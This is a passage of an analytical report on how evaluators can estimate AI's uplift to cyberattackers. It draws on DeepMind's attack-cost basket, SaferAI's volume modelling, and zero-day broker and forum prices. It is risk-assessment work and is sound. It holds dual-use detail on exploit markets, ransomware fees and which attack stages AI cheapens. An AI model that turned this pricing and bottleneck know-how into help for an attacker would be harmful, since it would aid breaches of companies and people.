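But incident statistics mostly describe victims that were easy to breach. An attacker targeting a particular company whose staff install fixes within days and are hard to trick may have no cheap way in. For that target, the price of a zero-day may be the right price to use.

### Which way the errors run

Some sellers cheat buyers or turn them away, so a baseline built on market prices overstates what an attacker can get without a model. An assessor who ignores this will underestimate what the model adds. Leaving out the cost of the rest of the operation also overstates what an attacker can do, but it does so both with and without the model. It can therefore make a model look useful to attackers who couldn't afford the operation even with the model.

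Market prices can also overstate what an attacker has to spend. If the attacker can get in more cheaply through passwords, deception or known flaws, a baseline that uses zero-day prices makes the AI model look more dangerous than it is. Advertised prices also overstate costs for gangs that get access directly from partners or have obtained a leaked kit.

These errors may not cancel out, because they affect different attackers. A newcomer with $1 million who wants an iPhone exploit chain may find only sellers who cheat or refuse to deal, so the baseline would greatly overstate what the newcomer can get. An established gang that will extort any company with a weak password has neither problem, and an assessor who relies on zero-day prices will greatly underestimate its capability.

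## The view that changes in attack cost and volume matter more than fixed budgets

Making an attack cheaper can lead to more break-ins even when the attacker could already afford it. In the earlier invented example, the attacker with $1 million could make 12 attempts with bought exploits at a 50% success rate, or 100 attempts with the model at a 25% success rate. The model therefore raises the expected number of break-ins from 6 to 25. Under the counterfactual test, this attacker gains nothing new, because they could already afford to break in without the model.

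People who hold the third view care about the other 19. They want evaluators to estimate how much AI lowers the cost of a whole attack and how many more attacks result.

The reason a model fails also matters less to attackers with many targets. Even if the model can handle only one target in four, someone attacking 100 companies still gets into about 25 of them. Bought exploits also cost less per victim at scale, because an exploit that works against many victims has to be paid for only once. The gap between 6 and 25 could therefore shrink a lot.

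### Which attacks become worth making

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, and give economics as one of three reasons. The economics fit in a simple model, in which an attacker weighs the chance of success per dollar against the value of the target. Let *V* be what a success is worth to the attacker, *c* the cost of an attempt and *q* its chance of success. An attempt pays on average if *qV* > *c*, which is the same as

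*q*/*c* > 1/*V*

An attack is worthwhile when the value of a success, *V*, exceeds its average cost, *c*/*q*, where *c* is the cost of one attempt and *q* is the probability that it succeeds. A valuable enough target is therefore worth attacking even when the chance of success per dollar is small. AI can lower *c*/*q* by making attempts cheaper or more likely to succeed.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates that a ransomware gang's attack on a small company has a 6.4% chance of succeeding technically, and that a successful attack brings in $165,000 on average, after allowing for the 70% of victims who refuse to pay. An attempt therefore brings in about $10,600 on average. If each attempt costs $15,000, even a gang with millions in the bank has no reason to attack. If AI halves that cost, the gang makes an average profit of about $3,000 per attempt.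 The gang could afford the attack at either cost, so a test based on its budget would miss the change.

Profits also pay for further attacks. Each gang in this scenario makes 200 attempts a year and collects about $2.1 million, twice the budget RAND allows an OC3 attacker for one operation. A budget fixed in advance does little to predict how many attacks such a gang will make.

The number of additional attacks depends on how many targets become worthwhile. If the cost of a success falls from $200,000 to $100,000, the new targets are those worth between those two amounts, and there could be a handful or many thousands. The model also leaves out the risk of arrest and holds *V* constant, although victims may buy better backups and stop paying as attacks become more common.

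### Google DeepMind's basket of attacks

Researchers at Google DeepMind argue in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, March 2025) that the main danger is AI drastically cutting the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or difficult. They propose tracking these costs with a "basket of cyber goods", a set of typical attacks whose costs evaluators can re-estimate as models improve. Statisticians measure inflation in a similar way, by following the price of a basket of typical purchases.

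The researchers chose the seven types of attack in the basket after examining more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past incidents. They selected types that were common, damaging and likely to benefit from AI, including phishing, malware, denial of service and zero-day attacks. The recorded attempts are good evidence of what attackers wanted from AI, such as help with researching a known flaw or writing a more persuasive scam email, but much weaker evidence of what AI saved them.

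Ten offensive security experts at Google then studied 13 major attacks since 2010, including WannaCry and SolarWinds, to find the expensive stages. They estimated how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat each stage without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days to dollars at $500,000 a year, and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

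| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of the total | Average cost without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malware or exploit) | 9 | 36% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance (researching the target) | 7 | 19% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing or encrypting data) | 5 | 18% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation (triggering the flaw on the target) | 4 | 10% | $19,300 |
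| Delivery (getting the malware to the target) | 4 | 8% | $15,800 |
| Command and control (directing the malware remotely) | 3 | 6% | $17,300 |
| Installation (keeping a foothold) | 2 | 3% | $8,300 |

The shares are more useful than the dollar figures, which are based on Google salaries that criminals don't earn. If a hacker costs $30,000 a year, as the December 2025 study assumes for a Russian professional, the $206,700 falls to about $12,400. The cost of every other stage falls in proportion, so the shares stay the same. But the evidence for the shares is also weak, because only one or two experts made the estimates for each attack. Leaving out one attack, SolarWinds, cuts the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500.

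With the shares, an evaluator can work out how much a saving at one stage matters. If stage *i* makes up a share *w<sub>i</sub>* of the cost, and AI removes a fraction *r<sub>i</sub>* of it, the cost of the whole attack falls by

*w*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + ... + *w*<sub>7</sub>*r*<sub>7</sub>

If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would cost 36% less, and the same money would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks (1/(1 − 0.36)). Halving the cost of both weaponization and reconnaissance would save 28% and pay for about 1.4 times as many. To double the number of attacks, AI would have to halve the cost of the whole attack, and on average no single stage accounts for that much of it. A model that only helps write exploits, however well, would therefore have a limited effect on how many attacks the same money pays for.

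This arithmetic suits attacks that start from scratch each time. A gang that uses the same malware against 100 companies pays for weaponization once, so cheaper malware hardly changes the gang's cost per victim, though it may still let a new gang get started.

A fixed basket of attacks will understate how much AI saves attackers, because they will switch to whichever attack it has made cheapest. Inflation measures that use a fixed basket similarly overstate the rise in people's cost of living, because people buy chicken when beef gets expensive. Rodriguez and colleagues plan to keep updating their basket, which should help.

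### The first test and the missing dollar score

Under the framework, once evaluators know the bottlenecks, they test how well a model handles those stages. They record how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and whether it can repeat the task across many targets. They combine the results into a "cost differential score", and a higher score means the model could change the economics of attacks more.

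For the first test, Rodriguez and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished hacking challenges. It solved 11, including four of the 28 medium challenges and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was highest at avoiding detection, at 40%, and only 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. It often got the syntax of commands wrong or kept trying small variations of a failed approach. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly made attackers faster and let them attack more targets. Much stronger models have since replaced this one, so the result is mostly of historical interest.

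Rodriguez and colleagues published a heatmap of potential savings by type of attack and stage, not a cost differential score in dollars. Their only dollar figures are the experts' estimates for attacks without AI, and it is hard to calculate dollar savings from these results. The model solved 30% of the malware challenges, but this does not show that it could do 30% of the work behind the experts' $206,700 estimate and save $62,000. That estimate represents about five months of an expert's work, while the model had at most 30 commands to solve each challenge. An evaluator would also have to subtract the cost of running the model and checking its output.

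Newer misuse data could at least update the basket. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted a year of attacks involving Anthropic's models by technique. Anthropic says the analysis covers 832 accounts it banned, and that attackers now use AI in the later, more complex stages of an attack. This matters for cost because an attack gets much cheaper only if AI helps with several stages. But a list of techniques can't show how much money the attackers saved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to look for bottlenecks where AI could give attackers meaningful help.

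### Estimating how many more attacks follow

The December 2025 study went further and estimated the number of attacks. It came mainly from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and applied the general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). The researchers modelled nine kinds of attack, using RAND's levels to describe the attackers:

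| Level | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing a company and redirecting its invoice payments |
| OC2 | Stealing data with bought passwords; phishing for passwords to sell |
| OC3 | Denial of service; ransomware against small companies; ransomware against large companies |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a smaller electricity company; sabotage of a larger one |
| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer |

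For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. For ransomware against small companies, they assumed 10 gangs, each making 200 attempts a year with a 6.4% chance of success. At roughly $800,000 of damage per successful attack, this comes to $102 million a year without AI.

They then estimated how AI would change each number, using two benchmarks to measure what a model can do. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely a particular attacker would be to complete a particular step against a particular target with a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They asked similar questions about the number of attackers and attempts.

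Nine cybersecurity experts answered questions about ransomware attacks on small companies, discussed their answers and revised them. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this took eight weeks and cost $10,000. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

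The study defines the increase in the number of attacks as

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker with AI × attackers with AI) / (attempts per attacker without AI × attackers without AI)

It calculates this for the best AI of late 2025 and for a hypothetical AI that has mastered both benchmarks. At both levels, volume rises most for OC1 phishing and OC2 data theft.

The OC2 result shows why people hold this view. The study predicts many more attempts by these attackers, even though the best AI of late 2025 did not improve their chance of success. An evaluator who only asked whether AI made them better at stealing data would have found no effect.

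The study gives the multipliers for phishing and data theft only as bars in a chart. It gives more detail on ransomware against small companies, with figures that also come from the simulated experts:

| | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that has mastered both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs (most likely value, with 90% range) | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year (most likely value, with 90% range) | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
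| Attempts per year | 2,000 | About 2,600 | About 4,400 |
| Volume uplift | 1 | About 1.3 | About 2.2 |

The bottom two rows come from multiplying the most likely values. The study's own chart uses averages, which the high ends of the ranges pull upwards, so its multipliers may differ. The ranges matter more than the multipliers because they are wide enough to include both a fall in the number of attacks and a rise of more than tenfold.

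AI also makes each attempt somewhat more likely to work. For the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts raised their most likely estimate of the chance of getting into the network from 60% to 66%, and of running malicious code there from 50% to 61%. They made smaller changes to three other steps. The attacker has to complete every step, so these changes multiply, making success about 1.6 times as likely. If the cost of an attempt stayed the same, each success would cost nearly 40% less. But the study's 90% range for the overall chance is 0.4% to 15%, which includes the original 6.4%.

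The human experts disagreed about whether gangs would use AI to attack more often. Some expected a big increase because finding flaws and writing exploits takes up most of a gang's time. Others thought gangs would hold back to avoid attention. On the number of gangs, some pointed out that the main barrier to joining a ransomware program isn't technical, since one program had asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI does not lower that barrier, but market prices could help measure it.

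### Expert judgement and observed prices

A supporter of market baselines can object that all of this rests on opinion, because nobody has observed how many ransomware gangs there would be if AI could solve a particular puzzle. An exploit price of $8,000, by contrast, is an amount that someone actually asked or paid.

The objection is strongest for phishing and data theft, where simulated experts made every estimate. When the researchers compared simulated and human experts on ransomware, their probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Volume uplift consists entirely of such quantities, so if the same gap exists for phishing, human experts would have predicted a much larger increase.

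The simulated experts also introduced an error by often giving a narrower range of possible values than the researchers had used for attacks without AI. If the original range has a long tail of high values, cutting off the tail lowers the average, even when the most likely value stays the same. This partly explains why the study shows AI *reducing* the number of OC5 espionage attacks, and it may also have hidden some improvement in the OC2 attackers' chance of success.

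The researchers reply that someone has to make a judgement because no objective data connects benchmark scores to real attacks. They would prefer controlled experiments that compare attackers with and without AI, but nobody can run a realistic one on an intelligence agency, and experiments can't test models that don't exist yet. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI compares its work to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. The US nuclear regulator partly rejected that study's findings in 1979, but the study had correctly warned that minor-looking failures could cause a serious accident. SaferAI argues that explicit numbers help in the same way, because critics can see which ones they dispute.

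This argument supports publishing the estimates but not relying on them, and the researchers themselves advise against using the numbers directly for decisions. An evaluator could use the price of an exploit to establish what one item costs without AI, which would be a better starting point than a Google salary, but couldn't use it to predict how many people will start attacking when the price falls.

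A commenter on SaferAI's post raised the more serious problem that the model multiplies its factors as if they were independent. If AI makes an attack very profitable, the number of attacks could rise sharply, and defenders who are losing a lot of money will spend more on security. The commenter would rather ask experts directly for the total damage, so that the experts can take these reactions into account. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked broader ones may have different scenarios in mind. But it agreed that holding attackers' and defenders' behaviour fixed is probably the biggest weakness of its models. This is a large gap in a method meant to predict how many more attacks follow when costs fall.

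SaferAI wants to try both approaches and is adding more realistic tests and incident data to its models. It has not yet checked the models' predictions against real attacks.

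## What a zero-day exploit costs: advertised prices, confirmed sales and production costs

Most of the zero-day prices an evaluator can find are advertised prices. Brokers publish offer prices, which are what they say they would pay a researcher, and sellers on criminal forums post asking prices, which are what they hope to get. Sale prices, which are what buyers actually paid, usually become public only through leaks, court cases or journalism. For an attacker who can write exploits, the relevant figure is the production cost, which none of these prices measures.

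The most quoted price is a $20 million offer for a way into a phone, but all confirmed sales of single exploits were for less than $1 million. Exaggeration by brokers probably explains some of the gap, but much of it arises because these prices are for different goods.

### What brokers say they will pay

Zerodium, a US-based broker, was the first company to publish a full price chart. The table shows the highest offers that Zerodium and its rivals have made for phone exploits. Most are for a full exploit chain. The most expensive chains are "zero-click", meaning they work without the phone's owner tapping anything.

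| Date | Broker | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 for an iPhone ($1 million in a temporary promotion), $100,000 for Android |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million for an iPhone |
| January 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million for an iPhone |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Up to $2 million for an iPhone, $2.5 million for Android |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | Up to $3 million for either |
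| September 2023 | Operation Zero | Up to $20 million for either, raised from $200,000 |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million for an iPhone, up to $5 million for Android |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Up to $20 million for a tool that can hack any smartphone |
| Early 2026 | Crowdfense | $5–7 million for an iPhone, $5 million for Android |

The Zerodium figures up to January 2019 come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation researched largely by AI agents. It contains some mistakes, and its figures are only as reliable as the court records, leaks and press reports it cites. The September 2019 prices come from CERT-EU's *Android exploits commanding higher price than ever before* (2019), a memo from the EU institutions' security team.

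All of these offers are maximum prices. SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports that Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, offered $10,000 to $9 million per submission, with the top price for a zero-click chain that arrives by text message. Crowdfense said it would consider only fully working, top-quality exploits and would price partial chains in proportion, so a researcher whose chain works only on older phones would presumably receive much less.

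Offers are also a form of advertising. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, cited high demand when it raised its top offer a hundredfold in one announcement, but phones can't have become a hundred times harder to hack so suddenly. Krebs on Security (2026) investigated a US startup offering million-dollar payouts for exploits and found that it was run by two convicted felons whose earlier ventures included fake intelligence companies. Such an offer is evidence of a price only if the company is known to have paid a similar amount.

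Even a price list published in good faith can be out of date. When Operation Zero made its $20 million offer, the highest public offers from Zerodium and Crowdfense were $2.5 million and $3 million. SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits* reports that Operation Zero's head, Sergey Zelenyuk, thought both rivals were paying more than they advertised and hadn't updated their lists. Zelenyuk had an interest in making $20 million look normal, but Crowdfense more than doubled its iPhone offer the following year.

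According to the compilation, Zelenyuk cut the $20 million offer to $2.5 million in August 2025, but the TechCrunch article it cites doesn't mention a cut, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on the claim. Zerodium's price series has ended. SecurityWeek found that the company appeared to have closed in early 2025, leaving only an encryption key on its website. TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, from the security company Trend Micro, surveyed the price lists that were still public in early 2026. Crowdfense's phone prices were the same as in 2024, perhaps because the market had been flat or because nobody had updated the page.

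Offers are more useful for comparing targets on one broker's list, since any exaggeration probably affects them all. In September 2019 Zerodium offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time. Its head, Chaouki Bekrar, said that a large supply of iPhone exploits was pushing their price down, while Android's security was improving. An evaluator can learn something about relative scarcity from these offers even if Zerodium never paid anyone the advertised $2.5 million.

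Dellago, Simpson and Woods found in *Characterising 0-Day Exploit Brokers* (2022) that brokers' published prices rose about 44% a year, which means they doubled roughly every two years. But the rate depends a lot on the dates and brokers chosen. Zerodium's iPhone offer rose by about 55% a year between November 2015 and January 2019. From that 2019 offer to the top of Crowdfense's range in 2024, the increase was a little under 30% a year.

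By Mark Dowd's count, an iPhone exploit chain also grew from about five components in 2015 to about ten in 2019. At a constant price per component, the price of a chain would have doubled, but Zerodium's offer quadrupled. About half of the growth, measured in doublings, could therefore be payment for more work. The 44% figure is also based on advertised prices, and too few sales of similar exploits are known to tell whether actual prices rose as fast.

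### What buyers have actually paid

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists these sales, among others:

| Date | Exploit | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2007 | Linux zero-day | A US government agency | $50,000 |
| 2012 | iPhone exploit | A US government contractor | $250,000, including a 15% broker's commission |
| 2013–2015 | Three exploits for Adobe Flash | Hacking Team | $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000, all non-exclusive |
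| 2014 | Windows exploit for gaining higher privileges | Hacking Team | $95,000, exclusive |
| 2014–2015 | Adobe Reader exploit | Hacking Team | $80,500, exclusive |
| 2016 | Tool for getting past an iPhone 5C's passcode | FBI | $900,000 |
| By 2025 | Eight exploits stolen from a US contractor | Operation Zero | $1.3 million in total |

The Linux sale shows how much one exploit's price can vary. Charlie Miller, the researcher who sold it, described the negotiations in a 2007 paper. One agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. An evaluator who knew only one of these figures could be off by a factor of eight.

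The best evidence of how exploit prices are ordinarily negotiated comes from the emails of Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, which leaked in 2015. Vlad Tsyrklevich analysed the company's purchases. The seller of the Windows exploit lowered the price from $150,000 to $95,000, and the seller of the Reader exploit from $100,000 to $80,500. Hacking Team paid for at least two of the Flash exploits in monthly instalments, presumably so that it could stop paying if Adobe fixed the flaw. Loeb (2016) noted that the buyers and sellers in these emails had little trust in each other.

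These prices were far below the phone offers of the time, but each was for a single desktop software exploit. The 2012 phone sale was at the top of the $100,000 to $250,000 range that *Forbes* gave for iPhone exploits that year.

The closest thing to a confirmed price for a modern phone chain is the $900,000 the FBI paid to unlock an iPhone 5C after the San Bernardino shooting. The *Washington Post* reported in 2021 that the seller was Azimuth Security. The comparison is loose because the FBI had the phone in its hands and needed only a way around the passcode on one old model, not a remote attack. In 2016, the year of the purchase, Zerodium was offering $1.5 million for a remote iPhone chain. The FBI's payment for something less powerful makes that offer look plausible, although the FBI needed the tool quickly, which may have raised the price.

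Peter Williams's sales to Operation Zero look like evidence of the opposite. Williams, who pleaded guilty in 2025, ran Trenchant, the part of L3Harris that makes exploits. *Former U.S. Defense contractor executive sentenced for selling zero-day exploits* (Paganini, 2026) reports that he was sentenced to just over seven years in prison, and Arghire reported US sanctions on Operation Zero the same week. Williams sold eight exploits for $1.3 million, an average of $162,500 each. The compilation calculates that the $20 million offer is more than 120 times that average, and calls this ratio the most important data point in modern pricing analysis.

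The ratio of over 120 compares different goods. The $20 million offer was for a full phone exploit chain, while the US Justice Department described what Williams sold as exploit components. If a chain needs ten components of equal value, the offer comes to $2 million per component and the ratio falls to about 12. This is only a rough guide, because some components are much harder to build than others.

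Williams had also stolen the exploits, so any payment was profit, and he could hardly sell them to the allied governments that were Trenchant's customers. A broker who understood his position could bid low. The exploits weren't exclusive either, because L3Harris still had them and could have had the flaws fixed if it noticed the theft. The broker also paid less than it had agreed to. Williams signed one contract for $2 million in December 2023, more than he ever received in total.

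The case shows that a state-linked buyer can sometimes get professional-grade exploits for much less than they would cost to commission. It can't show that Operation Zero's real price for an iPhone chain is a small fraction of its offer.

All of these sales became public because someone leaked, confessed, talked to a reporter or went to court. Deals that stayed secret could be systematically larger. One check on this is a big buyer's budget. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency budgeted $25.1 million for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities in 2013. That would have bought a hundred exploits at the top iPhone price of 2012, but only three iPhone chains at the top of Crowdfense's current range. Either budgets have grown a lot, or governments buy few chains at those prices.

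### What it costs to build one, and how long it lasts

An attacker with skilled staff can build an exploit instead of buying one. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, provides the most detailed evidence on this. It examines more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group, dating from 2002 to 2016. After finding a usable flaw, the group took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit.

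Twenty-two days of exploit writing cost about $30,000 at the $500,000 a year that Google DeepMind's researchers assumed for a security expert, and about $1,800 at the $30,000 a year that SaferAI's study assumed for a Russian professional. Neither figure includes the search for the flaw or the salaries of people whose exploits never worked. Hacking Team paid $39,000 to $95,000 for its exploits, somewhat more than the labour cost at the higher rate, which is roughly what one would expect if the seller also had to cover the search.

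For phone chains, however, the advertised price is far above the estimated cost of the components. Ten components at $30,000 each come to $300,000, while Crowdfense offers $5 million or more for an iPhone chain. Some of the difference pays for finding vulnerabilities and making the components work together reliably. The rest presumably reflects scarcity, since few people can do this work and several governments want the chains. The 22-day median also covers exploits of all kinds, most of them for older, less well-defended software, so a component of a current iPhone chain probably takes much longer to develop.

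Ablon and Bogart also estimated that these exploits and the flaws behind them remained zero-days for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted no more than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Outsiders learned of about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical stockpile over a year.

An exploit is worth more to a buyer when other people are unlikely to find the same flaw soon, because the buyer is paying for exclusive use. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, a buyer can reasonably expect to keep that exclusive use for several years.

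The same figures are much less comforting for a chain, because it stops working when any component does. Suppose each component fails independently and at a constant rate, with an average life of 6.9 years. The chance that a chain of *n* components survives *t* years is then

*e*<sup>−*nt*/6.9</sup>

A single exploit has an 87% chance of lasting a year, and a chain of ten has a 23% chance. These figures assume that exploits die at a constant rate, which is a simplification but fits Ablon and Bogart's results fairly well. A constant rate predicts that 20% of exploits die within 18 months, while they found 25%, and that 25% survive for nine and a half years, which matches their result.

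These survival chances are probably too high for today. The data came from one group, whose exploits may have been unusually good or obscure. Phone makers have sped up their updates since 2016, and AI tools now find many more flaws. Routine updates can also break an exploit even if no one has discovered the flaw it uses.

### Phones, servers and routers

Most attackers who break into companies don't need to hack a phone. TrendAI's survey of broker lists includes Crowdfense's offers for exploits in business software and network equipment, which are much lower than those for phones. *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026), by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, summarises forum adverts the company saw in May and gives asking prices to compare with these offers.

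| Target | Crowdfense's offer, early 2026 | Forum asking price, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million | – |
| Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | $1.5 million | – |
| Windows, zero-click chain | $1 million | – |
| WordPress (website software) | $500,000 | $105,000 |
| Microsoft Word or Excel | $500,000 | $180,000 for Word, $100,000 for Excel |
| Microsoft Outlook | $300,000 | $100,000 |
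| Microsoft Exchange (mail server) | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Firewalls and routers from Cisco, Fortinet and others | $75,000–100,000 | – |
| Cheaper routers from D-Link, Netgear and others | $50,000 | – |

An exploit for a company's firewall therefore costs at most a fiftieth as much as an iPhone exploit chain, but it may well be more useful to a criminal who wants to get into a company network.

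TrendAI argues that such "edge devices", which sit between a network and the internet, are underpriced for the access they give. TrendAI runs Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers to hack fully updated devices and reports the flaws to the makers. Crowdfense offers 20 to 40 times the contest prize for a phone, but TrendAI estimates that it offers only two to five times the prize for a home router. The router comparison is shaky because prizes went as low as $3,000, and a $50,000 offer is about 17 times that. Prices may also be low because router flaws are easy to find. Either way, a state group can afford to use up a $100,000 exploit on one campaign but will be much more reluctant to risk a $7 million one.

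Oddly, every forum price is below the broker's offer for the same software. If the WordPress exploit really worked as advertised, its owner could apparently sell it to a broker for nearly five times as much. Herley and Florêncio noticed the same problem with stolen bank accounts. An honest seller may be unable to deal with a broker, or may plan to sell several copies, and a broker pays less than its maximum for a typical exploit. But some of these goods are probably not what their sellers claim. For example, the seller of the $200,000 Exchange "zero-day" cited flaws that Microsoft had patched in 2021.

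Average exploit prices on forums have been roughly stable for a few years. Virus Bulletin's *Dark deals* counted about 550 exploits on offer in 2023 and 2024, including some for flaws that were already public. Prices averaged around $100,000 for remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, and around $60,000 for privilege escalation, which gives an attacker who is already inside more control. According to the presentation, prices depend on factors including the type of exploit, how widely used the target system is, how many copies the seller will sell and the seller's reputation.

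Both averages are far above Allodi's figure of roughly $3,000, probably because most exploits in that market were n-days. Averaging zero-day and n-day prices together would give a meaningless figure.

BI.ZONE, a Russian security company, conducted the largest recent study of zero-day adverts, covering listings from January to October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers and WordPress for 15%. By exploit type, remote code execution made up 34% and privilege escalation 27% (Antipov, 2026, *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*). Phones were not among the leading categories, which fits the view that exploit chains for phones are sold elsewhere.

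Almost all the WordPress offers were for plugins, the add-ons that other developers write, and only one was for WordPress itself. A plugin exploit works only on sites that have installed the plugin, so Crowdfense's $500,000 isn't a good guide to its price. An advert in Positive Technologies' *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026) may be a better one. The seller, who didn't name the product, wanted $11,000 for an exploit that worked on about 1,000 systems. That is $11 per system, compared with a cent or less per site for the WordPress exploit, so buyers evidently don't pay in proportion to the number of possible victims.

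BI.ZONE didn't confirm that the exploits worked. Sellers said that the exploit worked on current versions of the software in only a quarter of the adverts, which is surprising for supposed zero-days, though others may have thought it was obvious. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that 77% of the flaws on offer never got a public description. Those could be real zero-days that defenders still haven't found, or flaws that never existed. Some deals closed in under six hours, so at least some buyers believed the adverts.

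### Turning a listed price into a budget figure

An evaluator should first establish whether a figure is a sale price, an offer or an asking price. A sale price is the best evidence, but only for similar goods sold at a similar time. Updating an old sale price with the 44% growth rate is a mistake. It would put the iPhone exploit that sold for $250,000 in 2012 at about $20 million in 2024, roughly three times the top of Crowdfense's price range for iPhone exploits that year.

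There is no reliable discount for converting an offer or asking price into a sale price. Hacking Team paid 63% of the first price in one negotiation and about 80% in another, but two deals with one buyer can't establish a rule. According to the compilation, brokers pay 30–70% of their advertised ceilings, but it includes no matched offers and sales to support this. A range from comparable sales up to the listed price is safer.

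Broker offers are normally for exclusive rights, which most criminals don't need. In 2024, one forum seller asked about $60,000 for sole ownership of a Fortinet exploit and about $30,000 for a copy. Governments have also bought shared access. Around 2011, the US company Endgame charged $2.5 million a year for a package of 25 zero-days, or $100,000 each.

The broker's margin matters because an offer is what the broker pays, and the attacker is the broker's customer. Individual brokers have described commissions of 15–17%. Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026), in *Mythical Beasts*, interviewed people in the trade and found that an exploit may pass through a chain of brokers before it reaches its user. If a researcher receives *R* and each of *n* brokers keeps a fraction *m* of what it is paid, the final buyer pays

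*R*/(1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *R* is $100,000 and *m* is 15%, the buyer pays about $118,000 through one broker and $163,000 through three. Resellers of complete spyware can take a larger share. When Ghana's telecoms regulator bought Pegasus, the reseller agreed to pay the spyware's maker $5.5 million and charged the regulator $8 million, keeping 31% of the price.

Upkeep costs depend on how long the attacker needs the exploit. A gang that plans to use it for two weeks can ignore them, but Ellis's estimate implies that an agency that wants to read someone's phone for 18 months will spend at least as much on repairs as on the original development. Disclosure of the flaw can also suddenly destroy the exploit's value. The Star's *iPhone hacking firm sues ex-worker over alleged theft of secrets* (2026) reports that Magnet Forensics, which sells phone-hacking tools to police, accused a former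 contractor of passing details of an iPhone flaw to a rival, which published them. *Уязвимость в iPhone нашли не для того, чтобы закрыть, а чтобы подороже* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Magnet said the publication drew Apple's attention to the flaw, and that a fix would sharply reduce the tool's value to its customers.

Suppose an evaluator wants a budget figure for a firewall exploit, starting from Crowdfense's offer of $100,000. A gang that needs a copy for one month might pay about $59,000, which is half of that offer plus one broker's commission. An intelligence agency that wants exclusive use and buys through three brokers might pay $163,000, plus repairs. The gang could pay less if the $30,000 forum price for a Fortinet exploit was genuine, so the plausible range is about $30,000 to $160,000. An attacker with $1 million could afford any price in that range, but one with $100,000 might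 spend about a third of the budget or be unable to afford the exploit at all, so the evaluator should run the counterfactual test at both ends of the range.

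## What ransomware programs, network access and hired hackers cost

A gang that can't afford $30,000 for a firewall exploit can often buy access to a company's network for less than $500. The ransomware may cost even less up front, because its suppliers take most of their pay from the ransom. Hackers' labour is harder to price, since breaking into a single email account has cost anywhere from about $100 to $75,000.

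Most figures for ransomware programs, network access and hired hackers are asking prices that security companies collected from criminal forums. The best records of actual payments come from a hacked ransomware group, companies that trace cryptocurrency, and court cases.

### How ransomware programs charge

Some ransomware-as-a-service programs ask affiliates for a deposit as well as a joining fee and a share of each ransom. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, puts the operator's usual share at 20%, though the share varies with the group, the victim's revenue and the size of the ransom.

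Of the three charges, a deposit is the best indicator of an affiliate's budget. The one-bitcoin deposit that SaferAI's experts mentioned would be about $92,000 at the average price in early 2025, more than many newcomers could raise.

The best evidence on fees and shares comes from LockBit, once among the most prolific ransomware groups. In May 2025 someone hacked the website its affiliates used to create ransomware and negotiate with victims, and published the database, which covers December 18, 2024 to April 29, 2025. Gray and colleagues checked the payment records against Bitcoin's public ledger, so their totals count actual transfers.

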